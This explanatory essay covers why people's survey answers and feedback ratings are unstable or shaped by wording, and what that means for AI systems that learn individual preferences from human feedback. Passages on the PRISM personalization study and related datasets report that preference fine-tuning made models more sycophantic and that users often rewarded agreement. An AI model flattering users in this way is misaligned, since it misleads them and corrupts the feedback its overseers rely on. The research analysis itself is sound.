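Some of these effects seem to be reasonable responses rather than errors that a better questionnaire would remove. A person who agrees to admit communist reporters after thinking about American reporters in Russia has remembered a relevant principle that they accept. Their answer is arguably better than the one they would have given without the reminder. Ghafouri and colleagues list presentation order among the features that an AI model should not learn from, but following that rule here would discard the effect of a good reason.

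Even-handedness requires people to treat unions and businesses alike, which they could do by allowing both to spend money or by allowing neither. In the American rerun, about 38 per cent allowed each group to do so when businesses came first and 43 per cent when unions did. Even-handedness explains why the figures for unions and businesses match within each order, but it doesn't justify a level of support that depends on which group came first.

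Asking about "welfare" instead of help for the poor may change what the question is about. Someone can consistently want the government to do more for the poor and to spend less on programmes they consider wasteful, so neither answer need be a mistake. An assistant would be wrong, however, if it saved "opposes welfare" and took it to mean that the user opposes helping poor people.

Whether the order effect on answers about abortion is an error depends on its cause, which researchers have not settled. People who have just answered a question about birth defects may assume that the next question is about other reasons for an abortion. If so, they are answering a different question from people who heard it first, and the two groups' answers don't contradict each other. Alternatively, wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason after a very strong one, as a medium weight feels light after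 a heavy one. That would look more like an error. Stark and colleagues doubt the first explanation, partly because in an earlier study none of the people who gave reasons for their answer mentioned birth defects. But the effect also appeared in Scandinavia, where people had seemed to find both reasons equally good, and neither explanation easily accounts for that.

Questions that ask whether to forbid or allow something are a milder case. According to *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, a paper on the forbid/allow experiments, people hold similar attitudes whichever verb they hear, but the verb changes how they express those attitudes as "yes" or "no". If so, both questions are valid measures. Someone who says "no, don't forbid it" may still be reluctant to allow it, and a reader who knows the wording can take that into account.

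A reasonable test is whether a person who saw both versions would accept the difference between them as a reason to answer differently. Many people would accept the reminder about American reporters, and some would insist that welfare and help for the poor are different things. Hardly anyone would say that a treatment is better because the doctor mentioned survival instead of mortality. The disease problem is slightly less clear, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400.

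### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback must also choose which question to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference fine-tuning, an algorithm infers what people value from the choices they make. It relies on a preference model, an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. If people choose in some other way, the algorithm will be wrong about what they value. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people choose, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

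Their participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, each move costs a point or two, and coins are worth one point. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. The most common preference model assumes that people favour the route that collected more points. If the two totals are s₁ and s₂, the chance that a person prefers the first route is 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), so a lead of three points gives a 95 per cent chance. A rival model assumes that people judge how far each move fell short of the best one available. The models disagree when one vehicle picks up three coins while driving away from its destination and another drives straight towards it. The first model predicts that people will prefer the route with the coins because it scored more, while the rival predicts that they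 will prefer the direct route because its moves were better.

In one experiment the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which suits the model based on points, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which suits the rival model. The second question had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people's choices towards the intended model. The third also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. With either altered question, the algorithm more often learned values that led to near-perfect play.

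This evidence is thin because each group had only nine people after the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In a follow-up with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted choices towards a model the researchers had not intended. Teaching people to apply a particular preference model worked better than rewording the question, although one of the two models taught did not carry over to a new game.

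Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard the shift as an improvement because they do not think it alters what people value. On their account, people choose based on underlying values that the algorithm cannot observe. A better question changes only how people turn those values into a choice, so that the algorithm interprets the choice correctly. They can check this in the game because they taught everyone the scoring rules and know what the algorithm should have learned. They also have a good case that "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. In their lottery example, winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. A question about outcomes will therefore get a different answer from a question about decisions, and both answers can be right.

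A critic could reply that the experiment assumes what Slovic denies, since the participants had values that did not depend on the question only because the researchers had supplied them beforehand. A user who compares two replies about a family quarrel has no scoring rules to go by, and may be working out what they value as they read. If so, a shift towards the preference model might be the kind of variation that Ghafouri and colleagues say a system should not learn, since it follows the wording. A better fit between the answers and the model also would not show that the system understood the user better. If an assistant always asks which of two drafts gets to the point faster, it will collect very consistent answers, and a model that assumes users like brevity will fit those answers well even for a user who would rather have the longer draft.

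## Why the same person answers differently later

In the 1980 election survey, only about half of the respondents gave the same answer in June as in January, although the wording had not changed. Zaller and Feldman report that on relations with Russia, 13 per cent of the sample switched between wanting cooperation and wanting a tougher line. On government services, 10 per cent switched between cutting services and keeping them. Everyone else who changed moved into or out of the middle of the scale or the "unsure" group.

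Some of these people may have changed their minds. Researchers need at least three interviews to tell how many. If opinions drift, a person's answers should become less alike as the time between interviews grows, but if the changes are random, the length of the gap should make no difference. Zaller and Feldman conclude from surveys with three to five interviews that almost all of the change is random. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what causes the randomness.

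### Three explanations

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people had no opinion on the questions and picked an option almost at random, to be polite to the interviewer. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In the strictest version of this theory, everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses. Anyone who changes sides between the first and second interviews must be guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third. Zaller and Feldman point out that Converse meant this strict version only for very abstract issues. For ordinary issues, he later described opinions as more or less "crystallized", but researchers could measure crystallization only by checking whether answers were stable, and that stability was what crystallization was supposed to explain.

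Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed the inconsistency on vague questions. A person might firmly believe that the government should do slightly more, but be unsure whether that is a 4 or a 5 on a seven-point scale, or whether "services" includes the army. Their answers would then vary around a fixed opinion. Achen estimated how vague the questions were and concluded that this accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported this in 2008 by averaging each person's answers to many questions on related issues. Errors in different directions should cancel out in an average, and the averages were more stable than single answers.

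Zaller and Feldman attribute the changes in people's answers to their mixed considerations. They object that "measurement error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers, yet researchers who use the term know very little about what the error consists of. Vincent Sartori had many thoughts about guaranteed incomes, but a clearer question would not have uncovered one settled opinion behind them.

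| Explanation | Who should change their answers | What an average of many answers should show |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | People without a view, at random | Nothing about those people |
| Stable opinion, badly measured | Everyone, to a similar degree | The stable opinion |
| Mixed considerations | People with reasons on both sides | The balance of their reasons |

### How much of an answer lasts

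Researchers can measure how much of people's answers is stable without first deciding among these explanations. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan did this in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), using a survey that asked Americans about 13 policies in early January 2014 and again in late February. Of the 1,137 people who took part in January, 513 answered both times. Each question offered specific policies as options, with the current policy in the middle, so people did not have to guess what a number on a scale meant.

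The model treats the position behind each answer as a sum of three parts:

y = βθ + ν + ε

Here θ is the person's place on a single ideological dimension, such as left to right, and β is how closely the issue is tied to that dimension. The term ν is the person's lasting view of the issue beyond what their ideology would predict, and ε contains whatever differs between January and February. The researchers then estimated how much each part contributes to the differences between people's answers.

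Averaged across the issues, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, lasting personal views, which Lauderdale and colleagues call idiosyncratic, for 42 per cent, and instability for 45 per cent. Instability was lower among people who knew more about politics (38 per cent) than among those who knew less (51 per cent). It also fell when the researchers reduced the answers to three categories (change policy in one direction, keep it, or change it in the other), because people are steadier about which way they want policy to go than about how far.

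About three quarters of the stable variation in opinions is idiosyncratic, meaning that it has nothing to do with a person's place on the ideological dimension, so inferring one opinion from another is risky. For example, a user who wants lower taxes may have a firm view on marijuana that an assistant could not infer from the view on taxes. In a later book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), the same researchers report that such opinions are also widespread in Britain and affect how people vote. They accept that some voters organize their opinions ideologically, and that others lack stable opinions or copy their party's.

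The 45 per cent does not settle the older argument, because the model puts guessing, vague questions and shifting considerations into the same term. That term would also include any real changes of mind during the six or seven weeks between the surveys, though there were probably few.

### Reliability, and what averaging can do

Reliability is the share of the variation in responses that is stable across repeated measurement:

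r = stable variance / (stable variance + unstable variance)

On the figures above, r is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the unstable parts of two answers are unrelated, r also equals the correlation between the answers people give on two occasions. r describes a question put to a population, not a single person. If everyone held almost the same view, r would be low even if each person were as steady as before, because people's stable views would differ little. r also depends on the questions and the method. Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, attribute 76 per cent of the variation in answers to issue questions to what the questions were meant to measure, and 23 per cent to random error.

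The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k answers:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 4/7, averaging three answers gives a reliability of (12/7) / (15/7) = 0.80, and averaging ten gives 0.93. Averaging leaves the stable part of the answer unchanged, while the variance of the errors shrinks to a third with three answers and a tenth with ten.

Averaging answers works only if their errors are independent, and wording and order effects make them depend on each other. Suppose an assistant asks for a view three times in one conversation, after the user has been complaining about a tax bill, and half of the error variance comes from that shared context. Averaging the three answers then raises reliability to 0.67, instead of the 0.80 that independent errors would give, and more questions in the same conversation could not raise it above 0.73. Yet the answers would correlate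 at 0.79, so they would look more trustworthy than answers from separate days. A leading question that shifts every user's answer by the same amount is even harder to detect, because it preserves the differences between people and so doesn't change reliability.

Averaging answers to different questions, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did, also requires the person's opinions to be correlated. If people's opinions on four issues are completely unrelated, and each is measured with a reliability of 4/7, averaging the four answers cancels out the stable parts as fast as the errors, and the average still has a reliability of 4/7. So this method works well for people whose opinions line up along one dimension and badly for people with idiosyncratic opinions, however firmly they hold them.

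### Is the instability in the opinions or the questions?

If vague questions cause the instability, answers from people who know a lot about politics should be nearly as unstable as answers from people who know little. Earlier tests of this prediction gave mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, suspected that those tests had used the wrong kind of knowledge. They looked at whether people could correctly say, in both interviews, which of two parties or candidates stood further to the left on the issue, rather than whether they knew general political facts.

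One of their surveys asked 475 Americans in 1972 and 1976 about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61 for an average of all four, much as supporters of the measurement-error explanation would expect. But the correlation for the average was 0.88 among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues and only 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Across six sets of four questions, from the United States and Britain, the corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.34.

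In a ten-question survey from 2015 and 2016, averaging more questions made the answers of the least knowledgeable people almost no more stable. With 25 economic questions from the 1990s, for which only a measure of general political knowledge was available, the correlation over time reached 0.86 in the most knowledgeable fifth and 0.52 in the least knowledgeable. Freeder and colleagues conclude that the instability is mostly in the opinions themselves.

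The failure of averaging is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Freeder and colleagues note that less knowledgeable people often take extreme left positions on some issues and extreme right positions on others, which cancel out in an average. By the arithmetic above, averaging their answers across issues could not help much, even if they had a firm opinion on every issue and their answers changed only because the questions were flawed.

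Their results for single questions are more convincing. On every issue examined, people who knew where the parties or candidates stood gave more stable answers. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue where they knew those positions than of one where they did not, which rules out general carelessness among some respondents as the explanation. A defender of Achen could reply that knowing the parties' positions helps people understand the question. However, on most issues, people who knew the positions and disagreed with their own party were unstable too, so understanding the question was not enough to make answers stable.

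By this estimate, only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, and even those views may depend on party. Some people choose a party because of an issue they care about, while others adopt their party's position, and Freeder and colleagues do not claim to know which is more common. A person may also give the party's position in an interview because it comes to mind first. An assistant that gets the same answer month after month could therefore be recording party loyalty, and the answer might change when the party's position does.

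Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both missing opinions and bad questions as the main cause of unstable answers. They asked people to choose between two options, then repeated the question after a few similar ones. People have little time to change their minds within a single survey, and they did not seem to notice the repetition. Yet an average of 23 per cent changed their answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answering. Improving the wording of four questions from the election studies made no significant difference.

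They attribute much of the change to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness that no questionnaire could remove. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked for votes in four separate contests. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right in each contest, but 45 per cent of people did something else. Many people seem to divide their choices roughly in proportion to the odds. If they treat their own uncertain opinions the same way, someone who leans three to one towards a policy will sometimes answer against it, even with the same considerations in mind.

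In most of the repeated questions, people compared invented candidates described by lists of characteristics. Nobody could have had an opinion about those candidates beforehand, so the 23 per cent may not apply to views that people have held for years. The study is also limited evidence against Zaller and Feldman. Jenke and King put the same prompting question before the repeated question both times and found that this barely improved stability, but one shared prompt leaves most of what comes to mind to chance. Jenke and King also accept that shifting considerations may be part of the randomness they describe.

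People changed their answers more often when they had less attention to give. Those who had only two seconds to answer changed their choice about half the time, as often as if they had picked at random, compared with about a quarter of the time for those who had six seconds. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey, by money or family worries for instance, were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer than those who had not been preoccupied at all. A user who quickly taps one of two options between meetings may have an opinion that the tap does not reflect.

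### Answers that do something other than report

All these explanations assume that people are trying to report what they think. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 draft paper on public opinion research, argues that they are often doing something else. It applies speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of how people use words to do things, such as promise or apologize, as well as to describe the world. On this view, a survey answer can be a public act, which a respondent uses to support their side, present themselves as a good citizen or annoy a researcher who seems biased.

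After the 2020 American election, some Republicans told interviewers they had voted in person, though official records showed they had voted by mail. Republican leaders had been criticizing mail voting, and these voters seem to have reported what a loyal Republican ought to have done, since forgetfulness would not explain why their errors matched the party's message.

Researchers disagree about why people give partisan answers to factual questions. Some think people knowingly misreport their beliefs to cheer for their party. Others think people are sincerely guessing, and use their party as the most obvious basis for the guess. *How We Do Things with Surveys* treats the answer as meaningful political behaviour in both cases. The difference matters more for an assistant, because a user who is only cheering would want it to plan around what they actually believe.

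The draft also reinterprets some supposed non-attitudes. When researchers in an earlier study asked about a highly obscure policy proposal, a number of people answered as though the question were about a more familiar issue, as happened with the Monetary Control Bill. Their answers expressed a real attitude to that issue rather than to the proposal, so they were not random.

Speech act theory can explain why a person's answers change with the audience. Someone might consistently defend their party to a stranger and criticize it to a friend. The theory is much less able to explain why a person chooses a different invented candidate a few minutes later in the same survey. It is also easy to think of a social purpose for almost any answer after the fact, and the draft mostly reinterprets other people's findings.

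Experiments by the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker support a narrower claim, that people who have no chance to say what matters to them may say it through their answer to a different question. They call this response substitution. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes their experiments. In one, people read about Anne, who spent $250 on a fondue set that she used once, and Jane, who spent the same at a fondue restaurant. People considered only Anne wasteful. They rated her as less intelligent if the intelligence question came first, but not if they had already been able to call her wasteful.

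In another experiment, people imagined having excellent food and service at a restaurant and then rated its new décor and lighting. Those who thought this rating could convey their opinion of the restaurant gave higher marks, unless the researchers had told them they could add comments later. An assistant that asks users to rate an answer's accuracy could easily tell them first that they can comment on anything else afterward, so that someone annoyed by the tone doesn't mark the answer as inaccurate.

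### Stable opinions and what to do about the rest

Party identification is among the most stable measures in political surveys, and answers typically correlate at 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews. Among policy issues, Lauderdale and colleagues found the most stable answers on immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care, and the least stable on labour unions, followed by education and the environment. Freeder and colleagues found that views on abortion were moderately stable even among people who did not know where the parties stood. People can judge many of the steadier issues by their feelings about a group or a way of life, without knowing how a policy works. Some people also care a great deal about one issue, and Zaller has since revised his theory to make room for opinions that political leaders find harder to shape.

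The form of the question also matters. When Jenke and King asked people the same questions twice, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53 per cent changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. A move of one point counted as a change. A user's plain statement that they oppose a new road is therefore likely to be more stable than their rating of the plan as a 3 out of 7.

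Each explanation would lead an assistant to treat the 1987 teacher differently. If the teacher had no opinion about government spending, the assistant should ignore both answers, which seems wrong because the teacher gave specific reasons each time. If the teacher had a stable opinion and the question measured it badly, the assistant should average the answers, which would place the teacher near the middle of the scale. But the teacher never expressed a moderate view, and two opposite answers are too few to distinguish a moderate from someone who is torn.

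Mixed considerations fit the teacher's case better, so the assistant would do best to store the conflict between the teacher's two concerns. If asked to compare two candidates, it could explain what each would mean for both concerns without deciding which concern matters more.

It would also help to know what the teacher was trying to do. Telling a researcher that schools are in crisis may have been partly a way to stand up for the profession, and an assistant would miss that if it took the remark only as a view on the size of the federal budget. Similarly, if a user calls the food at a Thai restaurant terrible because the waiter was rude, an assistant that understands the purpose of the remark will avoid suggesting that restaurant, while one that takes the words literally may stop suggesting Thai food.

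## What feedback to AI systems reveals about individual users

Most of the evidence on constructed opinions comes from surveys. People may be more consistent when they talk to an AI assistant about subjects they choose, but that probably depends on the kind of response they give.

A user's answer to a question from the assistant is the feedback most like a survey answer, and the wording and order of questions can affect it in the same ways. A volunteered remark, such as a complaint about a landlord, is more reliable in one respect, because no question suggested it. But the user made it for a purpose that the assistant may not know. A rating is a quick reaction to one piece of text. A standing instruction, such as "keep emails under 100 words", seems the most likely to reflect a settled view, because people tend to write one only after the same thing has annoyed them several times.

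Different kinds of feedback on the same conversations can point to different favourites. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530people talked to four AI models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then judged them in several ways. The model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72 per cent of cases. But people's behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first or wrote the most to, matched their stated favourite only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. A system that learned from how much users type would often pick a different favourite from one that asked them.

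### Rating the same thing twice

PRISM, the dataset behind Kirk and colleagues' study, contains ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw responses from up to four language models, and rated each on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. In both datasets, some people rated very similar items more than once, so researchers can check how consistent their ratings were.

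Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. In the most extreme case, one person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version of it.

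These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 had the same response, and people can reasonably score different responses differently. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other. For the other three pairs, which meant the same thing, scores differed by more than 15 points 29 per cent of the time. The PRISM rate is also hard to reconcile with the average gap of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for all 683 pairs. If four fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the rest would have to average nearly 60 points or more.

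The clearest contradictions in PRISM are 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types, which they propose as a general taxonomy for human feedback.

| Type | What the rating reflects | Cases | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
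| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though not yet a settled one here | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

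The 57 per cent figure applies only to the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. A person with a settled preference would give similar scores and be left out, so the figure does not show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the different scores. But PRISM participants rated responses side by side, so a plain "Hi there!" might seem perfect next to a rambling reply and mediocre next to a warmer one.

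Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types need different treatment, even though algorithms that train models on feedback can already estimate how erratic each person is and how hard each item is to judge, and give unreliable ratings less weight. In their view, a careless rating contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some if one knows how the question was framed. They add that inconsistency is not evenly spread. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13.2 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

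That pattern may be partly a product of the scale. If someone scores almost everything near 100, their scores can't vary much, so harsh raters will look more consistent than moderate ones even if their views are no firmer. Removing inconsistent raters would then remove moderate ones too. The case for noise models is therefore fairly strong when the aim is to average over many raters. It is weaker for a single user, because an algorithm needs repeated ratings to tell how consistent someone is, and users have little reason to rate the same thing twice.

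*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of AI responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one response "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". With only 29 comparisons in the second group, 59 per cent is not clearly above chance. Still, an assistant could ask how strong a preference is and ignore the slight ones.

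### Moral change or noise

People sometimes change their answers for the better, and a system that ignored every change would miss these improvements. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if it comes from reflection or new values, but not if it comes from tiredness or a lapse of attention. They looked for both kinds of change in people's choices about who should receive a kidney transplant.

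Participants read about two invented patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight details, including how many years of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the details and the patients' positions shuffled so people would not recognize the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

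On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were steadiest when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less so when the details conflicted. Zaller and Feldman's model would predict this, since people with considerations on both sides should waver most.

Keswani and colleagues' 20 per cent figure is how often people departed from their own most common answer. Someone who does so 20 per cent of the time will give matching answers on any two occasions only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the three-day retest of AI responses.

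To separate change from noise, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail in each session. Many people came to rely more on the detail that mattered most to them. They may have worked out through practice what they cared about, which would be a change worth following. But their choices would look the same if they had become tired and stopped reading the other details.

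Another 153 people were unsteady in both their answers and the weights behind them. Because the researchers split the sample at the median on each measure, the size of this group doesn't show how common instability is. At least some of the change in this group seems to have been more than random error. In three of four tests, an algorithm that learned from one session's choices made worse predictions as the person made more choices. Random errors would make predictions poor from the start, but not steadily worse. The participants' priorities had probably drifted, though not necessarily for the better.

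Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices cannot show why someone changed, and that systems will also need to collect people's reasons. People partly invent reasons to fit their answers, but the reasons could still settle the clearer cases. A user who says "I hadn't thought about her children" has probably reconsidered, while one who says "I misread the question" has not.

### What training on individual ratings adds

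If responses are partly unstable, a system that learns from one person's ratings may do little better than one that learns from everyone's. Researchers often test personalized models on simulated users, but Kirk and colleagues tested theirs on the people who had supplied the ratings. Their 530 participants had taken part in PRISM about two years earlier. Each person talked to four models about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

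| Model | What it had to go on | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | All PRISM ratings, with settings learned from the user's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | All PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | No PRISM data | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompting | A written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training, which does not tailor the model to the user, produced about three quarters of the improvement over the generic model. Individual training added another 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. When people ranked the models after longer conversations, the difference between individual and pooled training was too small to rule out chance. People said they would pay ten cents a week more for the individual version.

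The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to memory profiles, which also give a model text about the user. Kirk and colleagues used small models with simple prompts, and they caution against applying the result to leading commercial systems. These models also wrote the shortest responses, which explains much of their low score. Among the first responses, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

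Preference fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on an AI grader's scale from 1 to 10. People tended to rate more sycophantic conversations higher, by 2.25 rating points for each extra point of sycophancy after allowing for length and other traits. The half-point increase would then account for about 1.1 rating points, close to the entire gain from individual training. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the sycophancy caused the higher ratings. The increase is also for the two fine-tuned models combined, so it is evidence about training on ratings in general and does not show that tailoring makes a model more sycophantic.

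People may reward flattery, and training may pass this on, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker and less uniform tendency in three other datasets of human choices. Compared with the alternatives, the response people preferred agreed more with the user more often than it agreed less, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The tendency was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

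When users made unjustified moral claims, the datasets disagreed. People favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models on an open website. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, they slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the role people were asked to play may explain the difference. If so, someone's apparent liking for agreement depends partly on where they give their ratings, and a system that learns it may be learning about the website. (Memory profiles can increase sycophancy too, without any further training.)

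### Agreeing with an old statement

What people say they want from AI seems much more stable than their ratings. In 2023, each PRISM participant wrote two to five sentences about how an AI system should behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written and asked whether it still reflected their preferences, and 92 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. Their views lasted even though the share of them who used language models every day rose from 5 to 32 per cent over the same period.

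However, accepting a statement is much easier than producing the same one again. The participants did not have to remember what they wanted in 2023, because it was on the screen. Krosnick's review of survey research shows that people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are asked about. Almost anyone would accept a statement that asks for accurate and polite answers, including people who had written something quite different.

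People can even accept a judgement they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the choice before asking about it. Some participants didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. The experiment shows why endorsement is weak evidence of a stable preference, although mistaking someone else's sentences for one's own should be harder than missing a swapped choice.

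A stricter test would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one, or show them a stranger's statement as well. If people accepted strangers' statements 85 per cent of the time, the 92 per cent figure would mean very little.

Almost half of the participants (46.8 per cent) edited their text rather than simply accepting it. Kirk and colleagues call the average edit of 121 characters small, but that is about the length of a sentence, and the statements were no more than five sentences long. Many people apparently found their old words good enough to accept but not quite what they would say now. Showing users the text and inviting corrections is a sensible way to get instructions they are willing to stand by, if that is all an assistant needs. But those instructions may not describe what users will like when they see it.

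### What people say they want and what they reward

Stated preferences are those that people report, and revealed preferences are those that can be inferred from their choices or ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two for 1,396 people in PRISM. Before talking to any model, participants had rated the importance of seven qualities in a response, such as being factual, creative or safe. The researchers measured text features meant to match these qualities and looked at how the features that earned higher scores differed between participants.

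Overall, people's stated priorities did not predict which of these features they rewarded. For example, the researchers counted figures and capitalized words as a sign of a factual response, but people who put factual accuracy first did not reliably give higher scores to responses with more of them. Response length, which the questionnaire had not mentioned, affected ratings more than any of the features chosen to match the seven qualities.

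People may lack insight into what they like, but the measurements may also be poor. Counting capital letters is a crude way to measure how factual a response seems to a reader. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others saw as strong on it. So people's stated priorities gave some information about what they liked, but were too general to show what a response should look like.

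Concrete requests were more informative. After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Longer responses generally scored higher, but this tendency was weaker among people who had asked for brevity in earlier comments and stronger among those who had asked for detail. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not help predict these differences. An assistant will therefore probably learn more by asking "Would you like shorter answers?" than by asking how much the user values helpfulness.

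Even so, personal information barely improved predictions. An algorithm trained on other people's ratings correctly predicted 65.8 per cent of the time which of two responses to the same prompt a person had scored higher. Adding information about the person, including stated priorities, comments and ratings from other conversations, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better algorithm with no personal information improved it by 1.11 points.

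### Why the gains are so small

Perhaps people mostly agree about what makes a good response. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by splitting each person's preferences into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w_u is the set of weights that user u gives to different features of a response, w̄ is the set that best fits everyone, and δ_u is how far u's weights differ from w̄. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, removing the personal part by setting δ_u to zero made no measurable difference, and weights learned from another random user predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own weights. The method can find strong personal preferences. When the researchers added artificial ones to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent.

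But people can prefer the same response and still disagree about the subject. The models in PRISM were instructed to keep answers under 50 words. If every answer to a question about abortion is brief and carefully neutral, people on opposite sides may well prefer the same one. On other tasks, the differences between people are large enough to use in predicting their choices. In the kidney study, algorithms trained on one person's choices predicted that person's choices better than a model trained on everyone's, although the two were also different kinds of model.

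Another possibility is that people do differ, but researchers have too little data about each of them. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people reward length. The average effect of length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses on balance. But participants had a median of six conversations each, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half, averaging 0.02 across the features studied. Correlations were just as low for simulated people with real differences of the estimated size, so one would expect individual estimates from so few conversations to be unreliable even if people do differ.

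The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many rated conversations would be enough. In the simulations, the correlation for length was 0.044 between halves of about three conversations each. At that level, a reliability of 0.5 would take about 65 rated conversations, and 0.8 would take about 260. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 pairs of responses per person in Community Alignment and still found no gain from personalization. But people in that dataset picked one response out of four, so if each pick yielded three pairs, 225 pairs represent only 75 decisions, which may be too few to detect modest differences.

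Preferences could also depend on the situation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the effect of most features on ratings varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. The length of an answer mattered more when the subject was controversial or the prompt was long. A setting such as "likes long answers" would miss this however much data went into it. Variation between conversations also makes it harder to see how people differ, so a system needs more data.

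These explanations are compatible, and each seems to be partly right. People mostly agree on what they like in short, general-purpose answers, but they differ consistently in a few respects, such as length. Each person's preferences also vary between situations about as much as they differ from other people's. With more ratings, an assistant could learn that a user likes brevity. To learn that the user wants brief emails but detailed medical explanations, it would also have to record what each rating was about.

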